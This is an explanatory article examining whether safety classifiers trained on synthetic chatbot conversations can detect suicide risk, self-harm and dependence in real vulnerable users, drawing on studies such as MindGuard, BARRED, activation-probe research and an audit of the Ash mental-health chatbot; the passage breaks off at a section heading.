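# Can Harm Detectors Trained on Synthetic Conversations Work for Real Vulnerable Users?

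## What harm detectors look for and where their training conversations come from

A harm detector, also called a monitor, guardrail or safety classifier, is a program that reads a person's chat with a chatbot and flags signs that the person is coming to harm. The harms include suicidal crises, growing dependence on the chatbot, and delusions that the chatbot feeds. To build and test a detector, developers need example conversations labeled with the right answer. Real conversations are private and hard to find, so developers often have a language model write the examples. A detector built that way may not work for real people in trouble.

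Detection can fail even when a user discloses harm explicitly. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that includes alerts to parents. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers at the American child-safety group opened more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent account, and played four invented teenagers: one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. The chats lasted from under five minutes to an hour and all contained explicit disclosures, but no alert arrived. Two other test accounts had weeks of earlier prompts, and each produced two alerts. On one account, the alerts came three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure.

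OpenAI replied that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked that long and others had not, and it stood by its interpretation. An outsider can't tell whether the detector missed the disclosures, scored them too low for an alert, or whether some rule held back alerts on new accounts. The teenagers were also testers playing a part, and real teenagers may write differently.

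Sometimes signs of danger appear only in the chat. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at 29. Her parents, best friend and therapist did not know that she was suicidal, but she had told ChatGPT over months of conversation that ran to nearly 1,800 pages.

### What happens when a detector fires

The mildest response is to show a crisis line. Google's chatbot Gemini has a "Help is available" panel that stays visible for the rest of the conversation once activated, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. A detector can also change how the chatbot behaves. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they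 answer.

The most intrusive response is to involve other people. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes this process for adults who have named a friend or relative in advance. When an automated system flags a possible serious self-harm risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message without any chat details. However, Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of human reviewers who cannot keep up with the volume.

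Mistakes do more harm at some of these steps than at others. An unnecessary helpline panel is a small annoyance, but a message to a parent can do damage even when it is warranted. For example, one of Common Sense Media's invented teenagers lived with an abusive father. Developers therefore have reason to demand much stronger evidence before alerting a parent than before showing a panel, and a detector that is accurate enough for panels may be useless for alerts.

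### Three ways to build a detector

An LLM judge is the quickest kind of harm detector to set up. It is a general-purpose language model that takes a conversation and written instructions, such as a definition of suicidal intent, and returns a label or score. It doesn't have to be trained for the task, but its developers still need labelled conversations to tune the instructions and measure how often it errs.

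Model judges can agree closely with experts. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test of how chatbots respond to suicide and self-harm, used three models to vote on whether a reply met each item on a clinician's checklist. The panel agreed with individual clinicians at a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64 among the clinicians themselves. But grading a reply against a checklist is probably easier than noticing an unannounced crisis among ordinary chats.

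A fine-tuned guard model is a language model, often a small one, that developers train further on labelled conversations. For each example, the training algorithm compares the model's answer with the label and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. The model learns whatever features distinguish the harmful examples from the harmless ones, including accidental ones. If every crisis message in the training set has tidy punctuation and the harmless messages do not, the model learns to treat tidy punctuation as one sign of a crisis.

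An activation probe is smaller still. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, its activations. A probe takes one such list, *h*, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Developers fit only the weights *w* and the constant *b*, again using labelled conversations. The chatbot already computes *h* while preparing its reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a related design in Ash, a mental health chatbot. Ash's guardrail works on embeddings (numerical summaries of text), and its developers trained it on real usage instead of invented examples.

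### One message or many months

A single message can give a detector most of what it needs to recognize some crises, such as when a user writes that they have a plan to end their life. A message like "You're the only one I can really talk to" is harder to judge on its own, because it may be a passing compliment or may come from someone who stopped answering friends three months ago.

The second possibility is relational harm, which grows out of the user's ongoing relationship with the chatbot. One example of concerning use in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. To apply that test, a detector needs some information about the rest of the user's life, which one message rarely contains.

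Companies have begun to carry information from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs and the system keeps for a limited time. The company tested them on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. When the risk was spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. When OpenAI announced the summaries, they covered only self-harm and harm to others, not dependence.

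Slow harms are also hard to label. Rein and colleagues released 20 long transcripts, each about forty exchanges, in which testers tried to draw out bad behaviour. Eighteen contain at least one violation, and ten show emotional dependency. The labels apply to whole conversations, so they don't show when things went wrong. When clinicians tried to label the benchmark's shorter conversations turn by turn, their labels were too unreliable to use. A developer has to decide early whether to flag messages, conversations or people, and accuracy at flagging one is a poor guide to accuracy at flagging the others.

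### Five sources of text

Example conversations can come from five kinds of source, which differ in how far they stand from a person at risk.

Fully synthetic text is the furthest from real conversations because a language model writes the user's side without any real material to work from. *Empath* (2026) generated synthetic crisis-support chats in two ways. In the first, two models played the texter and the volunteer and took turns writing messages. In the second, a single model wrote the whole conversation in one pass. Neither method used messages from the real crisis line that the paper used for comparison.

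The health company Verily also used synthetic messages because real crisis messages were unavailable. For *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), its researchers had language models write 1,800 messages, half of them crises. More than half of the messages contain language errors, and nearly half use texting shorthand. Two clinicians sorted them into crisis and non-crisis with a kappa of 0.99. This high agreement suggests that the labels are reliable, but the messages may be too easy to classify, since the non-crisis half covers matters such as appointments, insurance and medication pickup, which few people would mistake for a crisis.

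To make real-seeded text, a developer gives the model a real forum post, medical record or therapy transcript and asks for a new conversation about the same situation. The problem in the conversation is real, but the model writes the wording, except for any passages it copies from the source.

In role-played text, such as the 718 conversations in *DistressBench*, a human writes the user's side while pretending to be at risk. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the *DistressBench* user messages, under guidelines that asked for imperfect syntax and emotional volatility. These writers know how crises present, but they are not in crisis themselves and they know what the text is for. It is debatable whether role-play is closer to real users' conversations than real-seeded text is, since role-play has a human author but real-seeded text draws on a real predicament.

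Public posts come from people who may actually be in trouble, and developers of health benchmarks already use them. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found 73 queries that mention suicidal ideation across the benchmarks it examined, and 62 came from forum narratives. But someone who posts to a forum is writing for strangers. The same person may tell a chatbot things in a different order, in fragments, and in response to its replies.

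Deployment conversations are those that real users had with a chatbot. *Beyond Simulations* audited 20,000 of them from Ash. Few researchers outside the companies can do anything similar, most obviously because of privacy. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) rates access to real therapy transcripts as "very limited" and names American health-privacy law and ethics review as constraints that synthetic data avoids. Consent is also a problem, because people in a crisis are not writing to provide training data, and a company that asks permission afterwards will hear only from users it can still reach.

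The cases are also rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, so someone reading at random would go through about 2,000 messages to find one. Developers can search with an existing detector instead, but the collection then leaves out whatever that detector misses. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times report, says that OpenAI's investigators at one time looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for self-harm or distress.

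Once the conversations are found, they still need labels. Expert labeling takes time, and experts disagree. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI reached the same verdict only 71% to 77% of the time. No detector can agree with every expert on a case where the experts disagree.

### How to read an accuracy figure

Suppose a detector reads 1,000 conversations, of which 100 are truly harmful.

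| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, often called recall in machine-learning papers, is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value, also known as precision, is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 out of 170, or 47%, so slightly more than half of the flagged conversations are harmless.

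All three figures depend on a threshold, the score above which the detector raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more harmful cases but also disturbs more people who are fine. AUROC summarizes performance across every threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The 1,000 conversations form 90,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless case (100 × 900), so with no ties, an AUROC of 0.9 means the detector ranks 81,000 pairs correctly. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but a company can't use it alone to work out how many false alarms its reviewers will face.

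### Three ways the data can shift

A detector can score well on one set of conversations and poorly on another. The cause is called distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build the detector and the data it is applied to in use. Here, *x* is the text of a conversation and *y* is its correct label.

Real users may word the same risk differently from synthetic ones. A synthetic user might write, "I have been feeling hopeless and I am thinking about ending my life," while a real one might type, "cant do this anymore lol, gave my cat to my sister." Both messages should get the same label, but a detector trained on sentences like the first may classify the second as small talk. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the mix of texts, P(*x*), changes but the right label for any given text does not.

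The prevalence, P(*y*), which is the share of cases that are harmful, can change. If the detector in the table reads 1,000 chats of which only 10 are harmful, it flags 8 of those 10, along with 99 harmless chats. Its positive predictive value drops from 47% to about 7%, even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same as before.

The meaning of the label can change too. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's parental alerts covered suicide, self-harm and violent activity; the company then added eating disorders. A detector trained on labels that follow the old list would miss a teenager's account of purging. The same number of teenagers still write the same words, but the correct label for those words is now different, so P(*y* | *x*) has changed.

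The right repair depends on which of these has happened. More varied training text can help with unfamiliar wording. A change in prevalence may require only a new threshold or more reviewers. If the label's meaning has changed, someone has to relabel the examples, because adding more text labeled under the old definition won't help.

### Train on synthetic, test on real

The most direct way to measure how much synthetic training hurts a detector is to "train on synthetic, test on real". Researchers train a detector only on synthetic conversations, then score it on held-out real conversations with labels. That score means little by itself, because the real conversations might be hard for any detector. A careful study therefore trains a second detector on other real conversations and scores both on the same real test set. If the real-trained detector reaches an AUROC of 0.90 and the synthetic-trained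 one reaches 0.84, synthetic training has lowered AUROC by 0.06. Scoring the synthetic-trained detector on new synthetic conversations as well shows how much an all-synthetic test would have overstated its performance.

*Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text* (Alshaikhdeeb, Hemedan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 94 articles and found that researchers most often evaluated synthetic clinical text by its usefulness in a later task. Synthetic documents could sometimes replace real ones, but they worked better as a supplement. The review covers clinical notes and records, which are much more uniform than what people type to a chatbot, so its result is at most a hint about harm detectors.

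The design also needs real crisis conversations, which are scarce. If a test set contains 30 real crises and a detector catches 24, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. Test data described as "real" can also consist of forum posts, and good results on those don't show that a detector works on conversations.

Researchers and developers disagree about how to handle this shortage. Some think synthetic conversations can train a detector for real people if they are made with enough care and variety. Others think only conversations from real users will do, because simulations tend to miss cases their designers didn't anticipate. A third group would train the detector on synthetic conversations and use the few real ones to test it.

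## The case that synthetic conversations are good enough for training

People who think synthetic conversations can train a working detector first point out that real examples are rare. MindGuard, a detector that the digital health company Sword Health released in February 2026, was trained on roughly 1,240 user messages labelled as self-harm risk. At OpenAI's estimated rate of suicidal messages, a developer who picked chats at random would have to read about 2.5 million private messages to collect that many. Two language models talking to each other can produce them without using any real person's messages.

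Supporters add that generating conversations lets a developer choose which cases to train the detector on, and that detectors trained this way do well on text outside their training data. The case depends mostly on the last claim, because plentiful and varied training data is of little use if the detector fails on other text.

### Scarcity and coverage

Researchers who do obtain real conversations often can't share them. *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a benchmark for judging suicide risk in Chinese group chats, will share its data only with accredited mental-health and suicide-prevention institutions that agree to rules on disclosure and data handling. This is a sensible protection for the people in the chats, but it leaves a small company that wants to build a detector without the data. *MHDash* (2026), a platform for testing mental-health chatbots, gets around the problem in a common way, by having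 a model expand labelled social media posts into conversations.

Public benchmarks don't contain enough conversational examples to train a detector either, or even to test one. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* found only 14 relevant queries from conversational benchmarks: 9 of its 73 queries about suicidal ideation and 5 of its 36 about self-harm.

An archive of real chats also contains only what its users happened to write. A developer who wants fifty examples of someone who describes a past suicide attempt but is in no danger now can ask a model to write them. These near misses matter because a detector trained only on crises and small talk will probably classify any mention of death as a crisis.

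*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) presents a procedure for training guard models on any written rule, using examples that deliberately cover different kinds of cases. A model lists the ways cases under the rule can differ, then possible values for each. The program picks a value and a label at random and has a generator write a borderline example that fits both. Two model judges consider the example while a third model, the advocate, argues for the intended label. If both judges come to agree with the label, the example enters the training set. If they don't, the generator rewrites it, and after several failures the program discards it.

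Mazza and Levi fine-tuned a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, with 1,000 such examples per rule on four tasks, including telling health advice from plain health information and catching a customer-service bot that revealed employees' GPS coordinates. On human-curated test sets, the model scored between 52% and 80% before fine-tuning and between 87% and 96% afterwards. It matched or beat every model in the comparison that had not been fine-tuned, including GPT-5-mini, which had generated the training data.

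Quality control made a large difference. When Mazza and Levi trained on unchecked examples, accuracy on human-curated cases fell from 85% to 58%. It was 53% when they trained on examples that a single model had written, critiqued and revised itself. Variety also helped. Accuracy rose as the generator drew on more of the listed values, although each addition helped less than the one before.

However, none of the four tasks involves a person in crisis. A ban on disclosing GPS coordinates can be stated in one sentence, and a model can generate examples of most ways to break it. Nobody has a similarly complete list of the ways people express despair. Synthetic tests also overstated the fine-tuned model's accuracy on three of the four tasks, by 5 to 11 percentage points.

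### How Sword Health built MindGuard

Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026), in *MindGuard*, applied the synthetic approach to mental-health risk. They first agreed with clinical psychologists on three labels for a user's message: safe, risk of self-harm, or risk of harm to others. "Safe" is a clinical judgement and includes messages about depression without suicidal thoughts, past trauma, and figures of speech such as "I'm drowning in work".

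The team then wrote about 300 scenarios with clinicians' advice. Each one describes the patient's problem, mood and way of talking, sets a maximum length, and lays out how the risk should develop. In one scenario, a person who lives and works alone makes lonely small talk for five turns. They spend the next two wondering whether anyone would notice if they disappeared, and in the eighth they say they want to die. Other scenarios stay ambiguous throughout or move from danger back to safety.

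Two language models act out each scenario. GLM-4.6, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Z.ai, plays the patient. One of two proprietary models tuned for mental-health conversations plays the clinician, replying without seeing the scenario. Before every patient turn, the program prompts the patient model to stay in role. Running a scenario several times produced conversations that differed in wording but followed the same clinical plan.

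GLM-4.6 also labelled each of the user's messages, working from a numbered list of all of them in the conversation. The team ran it five times and kept the majority label. Unlike a detector in use, GLM-4.6 had access to later messages, which could help it interpret an ambiguous early one.

Taking five votes from GLM-4.6 cancels out its random errors but not its systematic ones, and the same model also wrote the patient's lines. If it is systematically wrong about how suicidal people talk, only the clinicians' work on the scenarios and labelling rules could prevent the detector from learning that error. Mazza and Levi's poor results with self-revision are a reason to take this risk seriously.

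The process produced 5,812 labelled user turns. The judge marked about 62% as safe, 21% as a self-harm risk, and the rest as a risk to other people. The team then fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3Guard, a general-purpose guard model from Alibaba, on these turns. One has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the other has 8 billion.

For the test, ten licensed psychologists played patients in chats with a clinician model. Three other psychologists labelled 1,134 of the user turns, from 67 conversations. The table gives each detector's AUROC and its false positive rate (the share of safe turns it flags) at thresholds that catch 90% and 95% of unsafe turns.

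| Detector | AUROC | False positives at 90% sensitivity | False positives at 95% sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MindGuard 8B | 0.982 | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| MindGuard 4B | 0.981 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.970 | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 0.960 | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict setting) | 0.953 | 15.0% | 25.7% |

Llama Guard 3, from Meta, and gpt-oss-safeguard, from OpenAI, are general-purpose guard models that received Sword Health's three categories as instructions. Llama Guard's AUROC is only 0.012 below that of the larger MindGuard model. But at 90% sensitivity, where both catch 38 unsafe turns in this test set, Llama Guard also flags about 72 safe turns, compared with about 34 for MindGuard.

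The bottom row is the most informative because MindGuard 8B is Qwen3Guard 8B after synthetic training. That training cut the false positive rate at 90% sensitivity from 15.0% to 3.1%. Qwen3Guard has its own fixed categories, so part of the gain may come from learning Sword Health's definitions. Still, training on synthetic patients improved the model's results on messages that humans had typed.

### What 42 unsafe turns can show

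Only 3.7% of the test turns were unsafe, or about 42 turns from about 17 conversations. With so few, the difference between 90% and 95% sensitivity is two turns. A detector that catches 38 of 42 could plausibly have a true sensitivity anywhere from 78% to 96%.

The AUROC figures are uncertain too. The usual formula gives MindGuard's 0.982 a standard error of about 0.014, which is larger than its lead over Llama Guard. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this error suggests, because both detectors were tested on the same turns. But turns from the same conversation resemble one another, so 42 of them carry less information than 42 separate cases. MindGuard is probably better than Llama Guard on this kind of text, but the test can't establish by how much.

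The false positive rates also depend on thresholds that the researchers could set only because they had the test answers. A company has to set its threshold before it knows which users are in danger, so it may catch fewer than 90% of them.

The three psychologists who labeled the turns all agreed on 94.4% of them. They split on about 64, more than the 42 that a majority called unsafe. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.57, where 1 is perfect. High overall agreement is easy to reach when nearly every turn is plainly safe, and much of the disagreement was probably about the turns that matter most.

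More importantly, the ten psychologists wrote the messages while playing seven types of patient, including a 28-year-old marketing coordinator who is confident at work and guarded in private, and a 35-year-old married electrician. A language model had written the backstories. Each conversation lasted 25 minutes, and the psychologists produced low-risk and high-risk versions of every type.

Farinhas and colleagues used clinicians because they wanted natural conversation and plausible expressions of risk, which they thought purely synthetic generation would struggle to produce, and because psychologists commonly practise with simulated patients in training. For labelling, they argued that judging risk means weighing intent, planning, vulnerability and protective circumstances together, which non-experts can't do reliably. Sword Health wrote in its *MindGuard* announcement that role-play captures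 expressions of risk that "synthetic generation alone can't produce".

If psychologists do write things that models don't, MindGuard's result is more impressive, because the detector handled most of them even though its added training came entirely from synthetic conversations.

The psychologists and the scenario writers, though, both know the recognized warning signs and how a crisis is supposed to unfold. A user who is drunk, ashamed or testing the chatbot may show danger in ways that neither group thought to write. Proprietary clinician models also supplied the replies in both training and testing, so that side of the conversation was similar too. The test therefore shows that a detector trained on patients played by a model can work on patients played by clinicians, but leaves open whether it can work on real patients.

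Farinhas and colleagues ran a second test, in which an attacker model introduced a crisis into an ordinary conversation at a set point. With GLM-4.6 as the clinician and no detector, the chatbot continued without a safety response in 25.1% of conversations. Adding the 4B MindGuard cut this to 7.6%. Language models played every role, including the judge, so the result shows that flags can improve a chatbot's replies, but not how real users would fare.

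### Text from people who were not playing patients

Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, trained a new 4B classifier at Sword Health as a successor to the earlier 4B model. They used the same approach with a revised, larger training set, and tested the classifier on text from outside the company. On mental-health posts from Reddit, it flagged 89% of the self-harm cases and did not flag about 93% of the safe posts. On Aegis 2.0, Nvidia's collection of human-written prompts, the figures were 89% and 90%.

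The Reddit result is stronger evidence that synthetic training data works, because many of those posts come from people describing their own lives. The Aegis result is weaker evidence, because anyone can type an alarming prompt without meaning it. Both tests used single pieces of text and a selected subset of each dataset. Areias and colleagues also don't specify what they added to the training set, so the scores may not be due to synthetic text alone.

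They then tested a complete safety system, in which a larger reasoning model reviews each flag and dismisses those that look like metaphor or past history. The test used new synthetic conversations with plots from the same Reddit collection. Sensitivity was 92% when scored by conversation but only 57% when scored turn by turn.

Part of that drop comes from strict labelling. A turn counted as unsafe if any one of its psychologist raters flagged it, so many debatable turns probably ended up as misses. A system that only needs to flag a troubled user once per conversation can miss several of their messages and still work, but one that has to react as soon as danger appears can't. The detector's first flag came about two turns after the raters' on average, although the median delay was zero.

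Areias and colleagues note that real people in crisis may be more ambiguous, inconsistent and emotionally complex than the simulated patients in their study. They call validation on real-world conversations an important next step.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

Supporters can also point to activation probes, which researchers have tested on a much wider range of text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes only on synthetic messages and tested them on six outside datasets. The probes were meant to detect "high-stakes" interactions, where a model's words or actions, such as giving medical or investment advice, could have substantial real-world consequences.

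High stakes and harm overlap only partly. A doctor's report on a routine operation can be high-stakes even when nobody is in distress. A lonely user's hundredth goodnight message to a chatbot looks low-stakes but may be part of a serious dependence. A good high-stakes probe is therefore evidence that a probe can learn a broad, fuzzy concept from synthetic data, but it isn't a harm detector.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training data in matched pairs. In one pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is poisoning the sea near their town, while another teacher's class loses interest in a composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, and was told to make the two as alike as possible except for the stakes. The team varied tone, length, style and language, and generated about 8,000 messages in about three hours.

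Earlier attempts had gone wrong because GPT-4o signalled the stakes with a few telltale words. Pairing was one remedy. The team also had GPT-4o rate each message from 1 to 10 for stakes and for its own confidence, then removed messages with middling stakes or low confidence. It also trained a simple classifier that looks only at which words appear, identified the words that most strongly predicted the stakes, and removed the messages that used them most heavily. These words included "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes and "minor" and "whiskers" for low stakes.

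The cleaning only partly worked. The paper reports that the word-counting classifier reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data, so a detector could still classify most of that data correctly from vocabulary alone. One finished probe rated a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and its rating changed when the researchers deleted "emergency". But the probe far outperformed a word-based classifier on the outside datasets, so it had learned more than a word list.

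Those datasets included doctors' notes, doctor–patient dialogues, harmful requests to chatbots, and 540 social media statements from a set called "Mental Health". One of the six, about AI models using software tools, was synthetic. The best probes averaged an AUROC of about 0.916 on the six datasets, compared with more than 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages. They roughly matched medium-sized language models that used about a million times as much computation for the same job.

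An AUROC above 0.9 on such varied text is a success for synthetic training, but the test was easier than ordinary use. Half of the examples in each dataset were high-stakes, and the team had removed the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o had also labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may partly have learned how GPT-4o labels high stakes. On a small sample, the researchers agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time, more often than they agreed with one another. With a threshold that flagged only 1% of low-stakes cases, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend probes as a first filter that takes little compute and passes suspicious cases to a stronger model.

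The probes' weakest result was on the Mental Health statements, the dataset closest to a harm detector's job. They did worse there than nearly every language model in the comparison, including some very small ones, and McKenzie and colleagues wrote that they didn't know why. The probes made errors on short remarks such as "What's the schedule?" and on long posts that mixed suicidal phrases with polite or hopeful ones.

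A supporter of synthetic training could fairly reply that the failure may reflect a gap in coverage, since the paper lists psychological harm among the domains missing from the training messages. Developers could fill that gap by generating more messages. MindGuard's scenarios do cover psychological harm, and MindGuard did well on its own test. But McKenzie and colleagues had varied their data across dozens of topics and still left out psychological harm, and only a set of human-written posts revealed the problem.

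A small amount of data from the intended setting can recover some of the lost performance. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic messages, then on examples from the outside datasets. As few as 32 of these examples, half of them high-stakes, improved the average AUROC, and with more, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. Even with 256 examples, probes trained first on synthetic messages beat probes trained on the new examples alone. The researchers could run this experiment only on the four datasets from which they had set aside spare examples. Mental Health wasn't one of them, so nobody knows whether 32 real posts would have fixed the probes there.

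## The case that only conversations from real users will do

People who distrust synthetic conversations expect more surprises like the probes' poor results on mental-health posts. People at risk often hint at what is wrong, use slang or private codes, and reveal the problem over weeks. A developer can ask a model for more examples of anything they have already thought of, but they can't include an expression they have never come across, and generating more text from the same scenarios won't reveal what is missing.

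### Slang, hints and slow disclosure

Slang is the easiest part of this argument to document. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *VEILED-SH*, built a set of 10,003 prompts about suicide, self-harm and distress, most of them based on posts from Singaporean online communities. In discussions with ten local mental-health practitioners, they learned of expressions that young people use, such as "barcode" for self-harm scars and "sewer slide" for suicide. A language model's training data probably includes "sewer slide", and the model could use it if asked, but whoever generates the synthetic conversations has to know to ask for it, and the expressions keep changing.

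When researchers do ask a model for indirect language, they have to describe what they want. For *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025), researchers told a model to express a wish to disappear and die "cryptically", without mentioning death directly, and to keep it casual and not too poetic. They suggested small details such as a warm coffee, a funny cat video or a blank screen. The output may well resemble a depressed person's text to a friend, but its hints follow the researchers' idea of a hint, and a detector trained on them learns to spot hints of that kind.

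Starting from real text solves only part of the problem. Tan and colleagues anonymized some forum posts but otherwise kept the original wording, and had models rewrite others as chat messages, search queries or answers on an intake form. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 10% of the rewrites had changed how serious the message was, for example by playing down a crisis or turning vague distress into an emergency. The rewriting models had already passed an automated check meant to exclude any with a failure rate above 5%.

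Mpathic, a Seattle company, ran clinician-led tests of six major models. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or unfolded over a long conversation. The tests evaluated chatbots' replies, not harm detectors, but detectors face the same difficulty in recognizing these risks.

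Even researchers who rely on simulation look for real conversations. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to understand how people actually used their models and to make the simulations more realistic. Few developers can get help from three companies that hold real conversations.

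### The audit of Ash

The main evidence for this view comes from Ash, the mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. For *Beyond Simulations*, Caitlin Stamatis and five colleagues randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data, half from September 2025 and half from December.

Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot can recognize risk by itself and offer a crisis line. A separate classifier reads the user's messages but not the chatbot's replies. Its first stage, the guardrail trained on real usage, flags anything that might be relevant, and a slower language model then checks each flag. If that model confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

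The team ran an LLM judge four times on every conversation to find what the classifier had missed. The team had refined the judge's instructions by comparing its verdicts with those of clinical psychologists. Two licensed psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not, and a third settled disagreements. A conversation counted as flagged if the judge flagged it in at least one of the four runs for the September batch, or at least three for the December batch.

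| | September | December | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Judge and classifier both flagged | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Only the judge flagged | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Psychologists confirmed risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| User received no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, but in 77 of them the chatbot had offered crisis resources anyway. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. One user typed "SH" in the last message of a conversation that gave no other sign of self-harm. In another, Ash got the user to commit to contacting someone but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash calmed a user who felt an urge to self-harm, again without giving a number, and the user left a comment afterwards saying the urge had passed.

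In a blinded review of 600 randomly chosen conversations, the team also confirmed risk in six. This sample is small, but unlike the 80 cases, it doesn't depend on the judge having flagged something first.

One user in the audit had devised a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for things like suicidal thoughts or a self-harm scar. Colours showed how close the danger was, with black meaning "intensely thinking of it" and red meaning "about to do it". The user explained the code to Ash and later referred only to the shapes and colours. The classifier did not flag those messages. The chatbot interpreted them correctly, presumably from the earlier explanation, and offered crisis resources.

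The example appeals to people who want real data because a scenario writer would be unlikely to invent that code, but the classifier that missed it had learned from real conversations. A private code is new to every detector, whatever its training data. Reading the later messages together with the explanation helped, and a developer could probably teach a detector to do that just as well with invented codes as with real ones.

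### How much the classifier missed

If all 456 conversations that both systems flagged were true cases, the audit found 536 cases and the classifier caught 85% of them. That percentage is probably too high, because the psychologists didn't review the 456 and the random sample suggests that some were false alarms. The sample had six cases in 600, or 1%, which implies about 200 in 20,000. With so few cases in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.2%, but that would still mean only about 430 cases. The classifier missed at least 80, so it caught at most 81% of cases if there were 430, or 60% if there were 200. The reviewers of the random sample may have applied a stricter standard, which would partly explain why these estimates are lower.

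The audit also can't count cases that neither the classifier nor the judge flagged. Insel (2026), in *Chatbot Safety*, called the results reassuring but noted that nobody knows what the judge missed, so the reported failures are a minimum. A company announcement on Business Wire lists Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist who used to direct the US National Institute of Mental Health, as a member of Slingshot's advisory board, so Insel is not a neutral commentator.

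Some of the judge's misses would follow from its instructions, which describe a user's explicit promise not to act on suicidal thoughts as a strong protective factor. In most cases, the instructions tell the judge not to flag someone who makes that promise and is seeking help, even if the person has passive thoughts of death. This spares many people an unnecessary alarm, but Insel points out that most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when asked. The judge may therefore miss some of the people in the greatest danger, and the psychologists would never have read their conversations.

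The team's headline failure rate, 0.38%, is three failures out of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. The psychologists found no risk in 264 of those, and excluding them raises the rate to 3 in 536, or 0.56%, which is still low. Both figures describe the whole system, so a company that wants to attach a detector to some other chatbot should care more about the 80 misses.

Those misses don't fit well with the argument that real users write in ways no model could anticipate, since Ash's own chatbot responded appropriately to 77 of them. The wording may have been clear enough and the classifier weak, or Ash may offer crisis lines very freely. In a separate test, it directly answered a question about which state has the highest suicide rate only 5% of the time. Cases that no model recognizes would best support the argument, but this audit could find them only by chance, in the random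 sample.

The biggest gap is that the team never trained a second classifier on synthetic conversations, so nobody can tell whether training on real ones made Ash's classifier better, worse or no different. MindGuard's scores don't fill the gap, because they come from single messages that psychologists wrote in role. Slingshot could run the comparison by training the same kind of classifier on each source and scoring both on conversations that psychologists had labelled. An outside team would be better still, because four of the six researchers work for Slingshot and a fifth has received research funding from the company.

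### Standard tests and what they leave out

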